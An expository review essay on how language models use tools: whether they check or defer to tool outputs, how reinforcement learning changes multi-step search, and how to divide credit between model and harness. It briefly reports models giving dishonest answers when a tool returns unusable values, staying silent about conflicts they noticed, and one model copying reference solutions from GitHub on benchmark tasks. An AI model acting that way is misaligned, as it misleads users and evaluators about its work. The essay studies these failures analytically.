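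High agreement with a tool is weak evidence of a failure to check. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B sort research papers by subject, using a tool that predicts the subject from a citation network. The model agreed with the tool at least 97.6% of the time, and using the tool raised its accuracy on three groups of papers from 16%, 20% and 42% to 29%, 44% and 71%. Always choosing the best of the model's options would have raised accuracy to 41%, 62% and 93%, but rules based on the obvious warning signs recovered at most about a third of that gap. The tool also offered a score for flagging unreliable predictions, and in 83% of queries the model made a single call and never looked at the score, which is better evidence of carelessness.

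A test can separate reasonable deference from a failure to check only if it varies the reasons for trusting the tool. Reasonable deference should fall when the tool is less reliable, when the model has strong knowledge of its own, or when the result is easy to check. Yang and colleagues' results give some evidence on the first two. Six models adopted 74.9% of errors in search results labelled as highly reliable and 70.3% in results labelled as unreliable, so the label had very little effect. On questions the models could answer alone, they adopted about 54% of errors about facts that never change and 56% of errors about facts that change quickly. The difference should be much larger if the models deferred because their knowledge might be out of date.

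Another of their comparisons suggests the opposite. Six models adopted 40.2% of altered numbers from the code executor but only 1.8% when the same numbers came from the user, as one would expect if they had learned that interpreters are more reliable than people at arithmetic. The comparison is confounded, because the prompt for the executor also told the models to use it. Even if a model had a good reason to defer, that wouldn't justify keeping quiet about a conflict it had already noticed.

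### Can models learn to check?

Several experiments suggest that models can already check tool results much better than they usually do. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, altered one tool result in each of 31 maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 72.4% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 81.5%, but both got 100% when the harness made them reconsider before submitting. When checking was optional, accuracy stayed at about 80%, and the models called a reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials. When reconsidering, each model wrongly doubted a correct result on only one problem in 31. However, the problems were easy enough to solve without tools, and repeating the call returned the correct value, so the gain may be smaller on harder problems or with a tool that keeps failing.

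Sethi and colleagues got a similar improvement by requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. They conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering. The instruction also lists the kinds of unusable return that the benchmark contains, which may account for part of the effect. Every return in the benchmark was unusable, so the result doesn't show whether the instruction would make the model reject good returns too.

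General reminders helped less. Kraishan found that asking the model to check each result did not improve detection. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to verify conflicting returns with further calls lowered adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for the code executor and from 75.4% to 70.0% for search, with almost no loss of accuracy on correct returns.

Changing the weights has had mixed results. Kraishan cites an earlier system, PALADIN, in which training on examples of tool errors raised recovery from 23.75% to 89.86%, but the model could see those errors. Yang and colleagues tried to train three models to resist plausible errors in search results. The most consistent method, which used pairs of responses and favoured the one that resisted the error, lowered adoption of the errors by only 1.1 to 4.7 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised adoption in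 two of the three models.

Training might still be able to teach a model to check what tools return. When a search returns a plausible wrong name for someone the model has never heard of, nothing in the text may distinguish it from a correct result, so training has little to reinforce. Arithmetic would be a fairer test, because a rough estimate exposes many errors, but Yang and colleagues trained only on search. They did find that simple classifiers, given the activations of three models, could distinguish correct code returns from altered ones almost perfectly. The classifiers may rely on something superficial, such as the number of decimal places, but the signal they detect resembles the unused one about whether a model needs a tool.

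Xu and colleagues used another such signal without any training. Their harness measures the model's confidence in its program by averaging the probabilities of the program's tokens. If the average is high, the harness prompts the model to trust the result, and if it is low, to think again. Across eight models, this raised average accuracy on maths problems by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

Any training for this skill needs a test that penalises both too much trust and too much doubt. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the model should complete and one where it should stop, for example because a tool has failed or the evidence conflicts. A model that always stops or always continues gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. How well a model knew when to stop was largely independent of how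 well it completed ordinary tasks, so training that improves ordinary task completion may do little to teach a model when to stop.

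## Chaining calls, and what training for it changes

Some tasks need several tool calls in sequence, with later calls depending on earlier results. Suppose a user asks for the nationality of a film's director, and the model can search a collection in which one page names the director and another gives that person's nationality. The model needs the name from the first result before it can write the second search. *HotpotQA* (2018), a set of questions that draw on more than one page, contains many like this, called bridge questions. The entity that has to be identified first, here the director, is the *bridge entity*. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes how to build such questions by joining two one-step questions so that the second mentions the answer to the first.

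Making many attempts with one search each doesn't get around this, because every attempt starts again from the original question. Each attempt could find the director's name, but none could then look the director up. Within a single attempt, the question and the first result both stay in the context, so the model doesn't have to memorise anything. But it still has to pick the right name out of a page that may also mention a producer and a dozen actors, and combine that name with the unanswered part of the question.

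A model can sometimes skip a step. It may already know from its weights who directed the film, so it doesn't need the first search. It may also guess the nationality, since there aren't many likely ones. The questions often contain shortcuts too. In a manual check of 100 bridge questions from HotpotQA, *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) found that only 27% needed both steps. A reader could answer another 35% from one page, mostly by looking for the right type of thing, such as a city, because the decoy pages contained no good alternative.

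### Counting attempts and calls separately

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues measure chaining with pass@(*k*,*T*), the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts gives the right answer when each may make up to *T* tool calls. Raising *T* allows a longer chain of calls, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary pass@*k* without tools.

To estimate it for one question, they run *n* attempts with a given limit *T* and count the number *c* that succeed. They then calculate the chance that *k* of those attempts, picked at random, include a success:

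pass@(*k*,*T*) = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain only failures. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the estimate is 1/64 for *k* = 1 and 8/64 for *k* = 8. For *k* = 64 it is 1, because the choice then includes every attempt. The average of pass@(64,*T*) over a set of questions is therefore the share of questions that the model solved at least once.

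### One search tool, three sets of weights

Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 HotpotQA questions, half of them bridge questions. They trained the first with reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each question, with up to five searches per attempt, and was rewarded only for exactly the right answer. They trained the second to imitate one worked solution per question, which they built from HotpotQA's notes on which pages hold the evidence.

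All the models used the same search tool and were given the same instructions, so any real difference between them must come from their weights. The tool returned whichever of ten paragraphs best matched the words of the query, and only two of the ten were useful. The table shows how the models did on 100 new bridge questions.

| | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
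|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in 64 attempts, no search | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| The same, one search | 67 | 71 | 54 |
| The same, up to two searches | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| The same, up to five searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Average success of a single attempt, up to five searches | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |

The second row shows that the original model solved 67 of these questions with one search, so at most 33 of them test chaining in the strict sense.

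Reinforcement learning raised the number of solved questions from 77 to 81 but slightly lowered the success rate of a single attempt. The trained model caught up at about four attempts, and its lead grew with more. This is the main evidence that training did more than make the model more consistent, since greater consistency should help most on a single attempt. On comparison questions, which need two independent searches, training instead raised single-attempt success from 18.6% to 27.8%, and the number solved in 64 attempts rose from 82 to 86.

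Imitation lowered the number of solved bridge questions from 77 to 73. Zhai and colleagues attribute the contrast with reinforcement learning to the type of feedback, because both versions were trained on the same questions. But the amount of practice also differed greatly. Imitation took about 12 minutes and used one fixed solution per question, while reinforcement learning took about 55 hours and used some 16,000 attempts (16 per step for 1,000 steps). The imitation-trained model also became repetitive, averaging 14.7 different search sequences in 64 attempts, against 40.1 for the original model and 45.5 after reinforcement learning. A model that repeats the same searches gains little from extra attempts. The result suggests that imitating a few rigid examples can reduce performance, but it doesn't extend to imitation in general, since Szot and colleagues' models improved enormously by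 imitating a stronger model's records.

### Five questions gained, one lost

The net gain of four comes from five questions that only the trained model solved and one that only the original model solved. If each of those six differences had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model missed, and the imitation-trained model solved one that the other missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, though the comparison uses only one training run of each kind.

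Such counts can drift by a few questions, as other results from the same experiment show. On 100 maths problems without a tool, the imitation-trained model solved 89 and the original 84, although the training contained no maths. On the bridge questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 80 with a limit of two searches, 78 with three and 81 with five. When Zhai and colleagues simulated repeats of the experiment from each model's success rates, the gains ranged from 2 to 8 questions and the losses from 1 to 5, with an average net gain of 2.3.

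Failing a question 64 times also doesn't show that it is beyond a model. A model that would succeed once in 100 attempts still has a 53% chance of failing all 64. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the questions it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Under that definition, training can add almost nothing, because almost every short answer is in a model's support, in Lin and Xu's sense, so the model would eventually write the right one. Training can, however, make a very rare success less rare. Some of the trained model's successes were still too rare to count as competence. In the simulated repeats it solved 77.2 questions on average instead of 81, so it must have solved several of them only once or twice in 64 attempts.

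Zhai and colleagues write that reinforcement learning teaches new capabilities, but also that it reweights strategies the original model already had, without much enlarging the set. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the paper's account of the five gained questions fits the second one better. In all five, the original model's first search found the right bridge entity. The model then rephrased the first question, made its second query too specific, or picked the wrong name. The trained model's first search was nearly the same, but the model then copied the name directly into its reasoning instead of paraphrasing it. With a search tool that matches words, copying the exact name could easily determine whether the second search works.

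### Better searches or better use of results?

To find out where the improvement lay, Zhai and colleagues took the searches and returned paragraphs from one model's first successful attempt at each question, removed that model's reasoning, and had the original and trained models each write a short answer. With the original model's searches, the original model got 10 of 77 right and the trained model got 11. With the trained model's searches, both got 12 of 81.

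Zhai and colleagues see a mild tilt towards better search planning, partly because the trained model's searches covered 81 questions instead of 77. But those are the numbers of questions each model had already solved, which takes both good searches and good use of the results. The remaining difference is one or two answers. Every set of searches in the test came from a successful attempt, yet fewer than 15% led to the right answer a second time. The researchers attribute this to the bare prompt, which left no room for reasoning, so the test may reveal little about how the models use results when they can reason.

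A second analysis, based on *perplexity*, suggested the opposite. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. On 200 of the trained model's successful attempts, the original model's perplexity was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning and answers. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training mainly changed how the model used results.

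Search queries may just be easier to predict, though, because they mostly repeat names from the question or the last result. The imitation-trained model's attempts support this, since its queries had a perplexity of 2.73 and its reasoning 3.93, which is almost the same ratio. If two very different kinds of training give nearly the same ratio, it probably reflects the difference between queries and reasoning as text. The comparison lacks the original model's perplexity on its own attempts, which would be the natural check.

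*AI-SearchPlanner* (2025) and *s3* (2025) isolate search planning by using reinforcement learning to train only the model that searches, while a second model with fixed weights writes the answer. In AI-SearchPlanner, training the searcher significantly improved the answers, so better searching can raise joint performance without any change to the answering model. But the searcher still has to read each result before it writes the next query, and in s3 it also selects the documents that the answering model sees. In a chain, using the first result well and planning the second search are largely the same act. Perhaps the two analyses of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seem to disagree because the step that improved in the five gained questions involves both using a result and planning the next search.

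### Reinforcement learning without tools

The dispute over new capability began with problems that involve no tools. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the originals solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the original could solve nearly every problem that a trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach. They suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might go further, and Zhai and colleagues tested that possibility.

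The tool-free pattern is less settled than it first appeared. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine publicly released models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and none did after correction for the number of tests. The length limit can distort the comparison because original models tend to write longer answers. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one original model's answers and 12.2% of the trained version's. With a much higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their originals, while two with 7 billion did not.

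Real crossings came from a small minority of problems. Before training, one model solved two AIME problems equally often, each 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, it solved one 105 times and the other never. On 2% to 3% of the problems the model could sometimes solve before, training made it settle on the same wrong answer repeatedly, even though its performance on hard problems improved on average.

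Yang also found that adding problems makes such comparisons much more reliable than adding attempts does. This matters for the bridge questions because Zhai and colleagues had only 100 questions of each kind. In Yang's training runs without tools, the models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the original model only at around 200 attempts, and those trained by imitation stayed ahead up to 4,096. A bridge-question test that stops at 64 attempts would miss a crossing that late.

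A model could still have learned something new even if its pass@*k* fell at high *k*. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) traces the fall to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Pass@256 rose when training updates came only from problems the model had failed to solve in eight attempts.

### Longer chains and other tools

The broadest follow-up so far, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim that reinforcement learning helps differently when tools are involved. The team trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on function calling, database queries, programming with test results, terminal commands and a grid maze. The trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts rose, up to 128 in the main tests. The pattern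 held with two other reinforcement-learning methods.

The advantage depended on the number of turns, where a turn is one action and the response to it. The table shows the share of tasks that the 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, before and after training with the method Zhai and colleagues used.

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
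|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| Database queries | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |
| Programming with test results | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| Grid maze | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |

Some function-calling and maze tasks are impossible in so few turns. That can't explain the results in the other two rows, where a model can in principle submit a correct program or query on its first turn. The harness sets the turn limit, so a developer can reverse the ranking of two models by changing one setting, without changing either model's weights.

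Zhu and colleagues then compared individual steps by putting the 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations before and after training and scoring its next action. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of programming situations and 42.8% of maze situations. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7%. In a separate test on 191 failed function calls, it corrected 41.4% on the next try, compared with 27.2% before training. The model had become better at recovering from mistakes, which requires extra turns. Its reliance on those turns comes partly from the training set-up. When Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit during training, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 45.5% of programming tasks with a quarter of the turns, slightly more than the original model, and did no worse at the full limit.

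Small improvements of this kind compound over a chain. In an invented example, a model gets past each of a task's ten steps half the time, counting any recovery from mistakes. It completes the chain about once in 1,000 attempts, so 64 attempts will probably all fail. If training raises the chance at each step to 80%, the model completes the chain about one time in nine and will almost certainly succeed within 64 attempts. The model could already do every step, but measured by success within 64 attempts, it has gained a capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts such a change as new, on the grounds that training assembles solvable parts into paths that the original model lacked. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, since on longer chains, better reliability at each step and a new ability to finish can be the same change.

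Practice on complete chains seems to matter. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on single steps raised accuracy on new combinations by 10.0 points over imitation alone, while reinforcement learning on chains of steps raised it by 37.8 points. These experiments composed simple functions and did not involve tools. The result fits with Toolformer, which learned from calls generated independently of each other and could not chain them.

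Training can make chains longer or shorter. On bridge questions, neither the original nor the trained model gained much from more than two searches. *MTA-Agent* (2026), which trains a model to search with both text and images, reports an increase from 2.27 to 4.28 turns per question. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the median run of Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, fell from 150 steps to 98 on 113 programming tasks after reinforcement learning. The original model had failed 83 of those tasks, but half of the failed runs passed at least 86% of the tests for the required change. This suggests that much of the gain came from finishing work the model could almost do, though one run per task can't show what it would have managed in many attempts.

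Reinforcement learning can't reward a step that the model never completes. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes this problem in a model that operates a computer. The untrained model never successfully called some of the harder tools, so training on outcomes alone could not reinforce those calls. The researchers added a bonus for new calls that ran successfully. Imitation can supply a missing step directly, and some developers use it first. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tested a model on 270 software problems it had not trained on. The model solved 46.7% within eight attempts at the start, 51.1% after imitation and 60.7% after further reinforcement learning. Its single-attempt rate rose from 31.9% to 35.2% and then 43.0%, so in this case both kinds of training improved reliability and increased the number of problems solved.

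## Dividing credit between model and tool

When a model succeeds with a tool, a developer may want to know how much credit each deserves. The gain from switching on the tool also reflects the model's skill at calling it, so separating the two contributions takes at least four scores: one with both the skill and the tool, one with each alone, and one with neither.

### Four scores and two orders

In an invented example, a model with neither tool-calling skill nor a tool solves 10% of a set of problems. Training it to call tools raises its score to 12% even with the tool switched off, perhaps because the practice also improves its planning. Giving the untrained model the tool leaves the score at 10%, because it never writes a working call. With both the skill and the tool, the model solves 70%.

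That leaves a gain of 60 points to divide. If the skill comes first, it adds 2 points and the tool then adds 58. If the tool comes first, it adds nothing and the skill then adds 60. The tool therefore appears to contribute almost everything or nothing, depending on the order.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share out what a group gains by cooperating, averages each part's contribution over every possible order. Here there are two orders, so

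skill: (2 + 60) / 2 = 31 points

tool: (58 + 0) / 2 = 29 points

The shares add up to 60 and no longer depend on the order. The skill alone adds 2 points, and the tool alone adds none. The other 58 points, which statisticians call the *interaction*, appear only when both are present. With two parts, the Shapley value gives each part its separate effect plus half the interaction. The nearly even split therefore comes almost entirely from halving the interaction, and doesn't show that each part is useful on its own.

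A second invented system shows what the shares leave out.

| | Neither | Skill alone | Tool alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 10% | 12% | 10% | 70% |
| Second system | 10% | 41% | 39% | 70% |

Both systems have Shapley values of 31 for the skill and 29 for the tool, even though the first system loses 58 points if the tool breaks down and the second loses 29.

The shares also depend on how many parts the system is divided into. If the skill in the first system is split into writing calls and reading returns, and the model gains nothing unless it can do both, each half of the skill gets about 20.3 points and the tool gets 19.3. The tool's share falls by a third, although the tool and all the scores are the same.

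Large interactions are what one would expect from the formula in the opening section, which multiplies the chances of success at each step.

### Lewontin's bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) objected to this way of dividing credit in a paper about heredity, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two people build a wall by laying bricks, one can count the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks doesn't show who contributed more. Lewontin argues that it similarly makes no sense to say how many inches of someone's height come from genes and how many from the environment.

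Scientists often ask instead how much of the variation in height goes with variation in genes. Lewontin's main complaint is that they treat the result as an answer to the first question. The genetic share of variation depends on which genes and environments the population contains. If everyone has the same version of an essential gene, that gene accounts for none of the variation. A trait whose variation is entirely genetic may still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism.

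The same problem affects figures for models and harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks from real software projects. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7% of the variation in success, differences between models for 2.65%, and differences between harnesses for 0.29%. The interaction between model and harness accounted for 0.36%, and the rest was variation between individual runs. The 0.29% measures how much success varied with the choice among these three harnesses, not how much of the success depended on having a harness. All three let the model run commands, so that ability could not account for any of the variation, even though the model could not have run a single test without it.

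Lewontin instead proposes studying the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four scores in the invented example form a small table of this kind. A single division of credit fully summarises such a table only when the effects add up, meaning that each part makes the same difference regardless of the other, as in the second invented system. Lewontin thinks people assume this far more often than they have evidence for it.

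### Credit for a stated purpose

A developer can still assign credit sensibly after saying what the credit will be used for. In the first invented system, the score would fall by 58 points without the tool, which matters to someone deciding whether to stop paying for it. It would fall by 60 if the untrained model replaced the trained one, which matters to someone considering that change. These losses add up to 118 points, almost twice the total gain, but they are consistent because each is measured by changing one part while keeping the other.

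If one company supplied the tool and another trained the model, the Shapley value's 31 to 29 split might be a fair way to divide the payment, since neither could have earned much alone. But it would poorly predict what happens when one of them leaves. Even Lewontin allows that an analysis of variation can serve a limited purpose, such as predicting how quickly selection will change a population.

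*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) finds that benchmarks rank fixed pairs of model and harness more reliably than they rank models across harnesses. It analyses nine benchmarks with results for 54 models and 13 harnesses, and estimates the reliability of each benchmark's rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability here is the square of the correlation between the measured scores and the average scores from many more similar tests. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models themselves, whatever harness they might run in.

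A company choosing a finished product can therefore trust these rankings much more than a researcher who wants to know which model is better can. More tasks would hardly help the researcher. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of browser tasks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few harnesses. The estimates themselves are rough because most of the benchmarks had results from only two harnesses.

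### One model in several harnesses

In some real results, the contributions of model and harness come close to adding up. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for two models in the same two harnesses. Moving from a harness called SWE-Agent to a general-purpose one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's, at medium reasoning effort, from 46% to 12%. Each model lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points, and model and harness get the same credit whichever is changed first. But a third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points from the same change, so the pattern doesn't hold for all three.

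A current model shows a much stronger dependence. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores at six reasoning-effort settings.

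| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The rows for low and maximum effort give a two-by-two comparison with real data. Raising the effort first adds 45.2 points, and changing the harness then adds 35.9. Changing the harness first adds 80.5 points, and raising the effort then adds only 0.6. The interaction is about −45 points. Much of the gain from one change overlaps with the gain from the other, unlike in the first invented system, where each part was nearly useless alone, though a score that is already 98% also has little room to rise.

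The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's own earlier work stays available to it, and neither plays the games, so the 36-point gap between them at maximum effort is hard to describe as ability that the harness supplied. The gap is also easy to mistake for a difference between models. OpenAI's launch page gives the 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, and according to Vellum, which makes software for developing AI applications, the launch table compares it with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. If the Opus figure comes from the Standard harness, a like-for-like comparison would put GPT-6 Astra 32.5 points ahead instead of 69.7.

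In a third harness, the model could also write and run code, which it used to make its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which seems right. It would be odd to credit the programs to the code runner, since it only executed what the model wrote during the game.

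GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model than Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, yet its scores vary far more between harnesses than theirs do. Older results might suggest that harnesses matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% to 53.6% of software problems depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range combines two models, and the scores come from different original reports.

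Dan and colleagues' programming results fall somewhere in between. One of their harnesses, mini-swe-agent, has a single tool, which runs shell commands, and it stops any command still running after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
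| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The extra tools made almost no difference to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but Inkling did clearly worse in Pi. As a result, GLM-5.3's lead over Inkling was 4.8 points in OpenCode and 12.5 in Pi. The harness also affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

Part of what looks like a harness effect may come from the weights. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's own harness than in the benchmark's. One would expect this if the model had practiced a lot with that harness's tools during training, as Anthropic says of its standard tools. The comparison used only ten scenarios, and small samples are a common weakness in this research. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved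 GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, but each score came from 15 tasks, and repeating a test could change a score by 0.133.

A harness can also change how a model goes about a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research results using the research code. In Claude Code, the model took 41% of its answers from the text that the unmodified research code printed, and 3% from looking at a figure. In a harness called CORE-Agent, the shares were 21% and 31%. With the same weights, the model therefore relied on different skills in the two harnesses, and a single success rate would not describe either skill very well.

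### Several models with the same tools

Changing the model while keeping the tools the same shows more clearly what the weights contribute. Dan and colleagues ran five models in mini-swe-agent, each with the same shell tool and 50 minutes per task. The table gives results for all 642 tasks and for a subset of 51 hard ones.

| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
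| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

The tool can't explain these differences, but their size depends heavily on the tasks. The best and worst models are 10 points apart on the full set and 35 points apart on the hard tasks. Some of that increase arises because the researchers counted a task as hard only if at least two of five model families had failed it.

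The differences also reflect more than tool-calling skill, including programming knowledge, speed, and possibly memory of the answers, since the original fixes were public before developers trained these models. A model that remembers a fix still has to use the shell to apply it, but it has less to work out. Separating tool-calling skill from the rest would also require each model's score without the shell, which the study doesn't include.

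### With and without tools

Developers sometimes publish a model's scores both with and without tools. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, on the benchmark of the same name, which has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, web page retrieval and code execution.

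Some of the 7.9-point difference may come from the model being able to work for longer, rather than from the tools. In the run with tools, the harness also compressed the context every 50,000 tokens, which let the model work through up to 3 million tokens. The score with tools also depends on what the testers allowed the search engine to find. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the records for answers copied from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. An unrestricted search engine might have added more points, but those points would have come from looking up the exam's answers.

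For newer models, Vellum lists scores with tools of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's score with tools is almost the same as Mythos Preview's score without them. A reader who saw only those two totals could not tell that one includes help from a search engine. The totals also don't show how much each newer model gained from its tools, and the developers may have given them different tools.

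Even a complete record of what a tool returned may not show whether the model needed the tool. While repairing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds. The tool gets credit for all 351 if credit depends on where the answer came from, but for only 114 if it depends on what the model could not solve without GitHub.

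### A planner and a calculating engine

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, October 2026) shows in detail how the division of work affects success in theorem proving. Zhou and Li trained a small language model, with 135 million parameters, on induction proofs, inequalities and divisibility problems. They tested it on 218 new problems using the proof checker Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

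At first, the model wrote the whole proof itself. It predicted 96% of tokens correctly on a separate set of 48 examples, yet none of its 218 proofs passed. The main reason is that a single wrong number usually ruins a proof. On 20 easier control problems, the model reproduced each number correctly about 79% of the time, and a proof contained about 15 numbers. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all of them right is

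0.79^15 ≈ 0.03

One of the 20 control proofs passed, which fits this estimate, though 20 problems are too few to test it closely. The model got only about 9% of the numbers right on the inequalities, which made up most of the 218 test problems.

The model was much better at planning. With each proof it produced a plan, a list of five to nine operations chosen from a vocabulary of 194. The entire plan was correct on 117 of the 218 problems. Zhou and Li therefore gave the other work to ordinary programs. A symbolic engine carried out each operation with exact arithmetic, and a compiler turned the finished plan into a Lean proof.

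One inequality involved a polynomial in six variables. The model chose five operations that each removed a squared term, such as 2(*u* − 3)², and the engine calculated the remainder after each one. The final remainder was 28. Since squares can't be negative and 28 is positive, the polynomial can't fall below the required value. In its sixth and last operation, the model had to classify the remainder as zero, one of six listed square numbers, or something else, because the compiler ends the proof differently in each case.

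The researchers handed over the work in stages:

| Who does what | Proofs that passed, out of 218 |
|---|---|
| Model writes everything | 0 |
| Engine supplies the numbers, model writes the rest | 1 |
| Compiler writes the proof from the model's plan and the engine's results | 117 |
| The same, with the engine's latest result shown to the model | 191 |

The compiler uses the engine's numbers in every proof it writes. Reading the table from top to bottom and crediting the numbers with one extra proof and the compiler with 116 would therefore repeat the mistake from the invented example. The numbers added little at first only because the text around them was still wrong.

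The last improvement came from changing the model's input. In the third stage, all 101 failures began at the final operation, where the model had to classify the remainder. The engine had already calculated the remainder, but the model's input contained the value from one step earlier. Zhou and Li retrained the model with the current value in the input, and 74 more proofs passed. Giving the final operation more weight in training instead, with the old value still in the input, did not make up for the missing value, and the score fell from 117 to 110.

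They also tried two much larger models that write complete proofs, each with 7 billion parameters. One passed 18 of the 218 problems and the other none. These scores are weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics, since neither had the engine or the compiler. In a more informative test, the researchers put the engine's results into the first model's prompt as text, and it passed between 13 and 18 problems, no more than before. Like the untrained model in the invented example, it gained nothing from help it had not learned to use, though it also still had to write every number in the proof itself.

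The small model's success depends heavily on human design. People wrote the 194 operations and the compiler's templates to suit these kinds of problem, and the compiler produces a valid proof whenever the plan is correct. In a public library with 132,378 usable problems, 84,267 matched none of the kinds that Zhou and Li's system covers, even after they had added more operations.

In the final version, all 27 remaining failures came from classifying the remainder as a square number or something else. A program could do this perfectly with a short list, but the researchers left it to the model so that the score would measure the whole plan. Moving that rule into the engine should raise the score from 191 to 218 without making the model better at any part of the task, since the model would simply do less of it.

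## Philosophical accounts of where a competence is located

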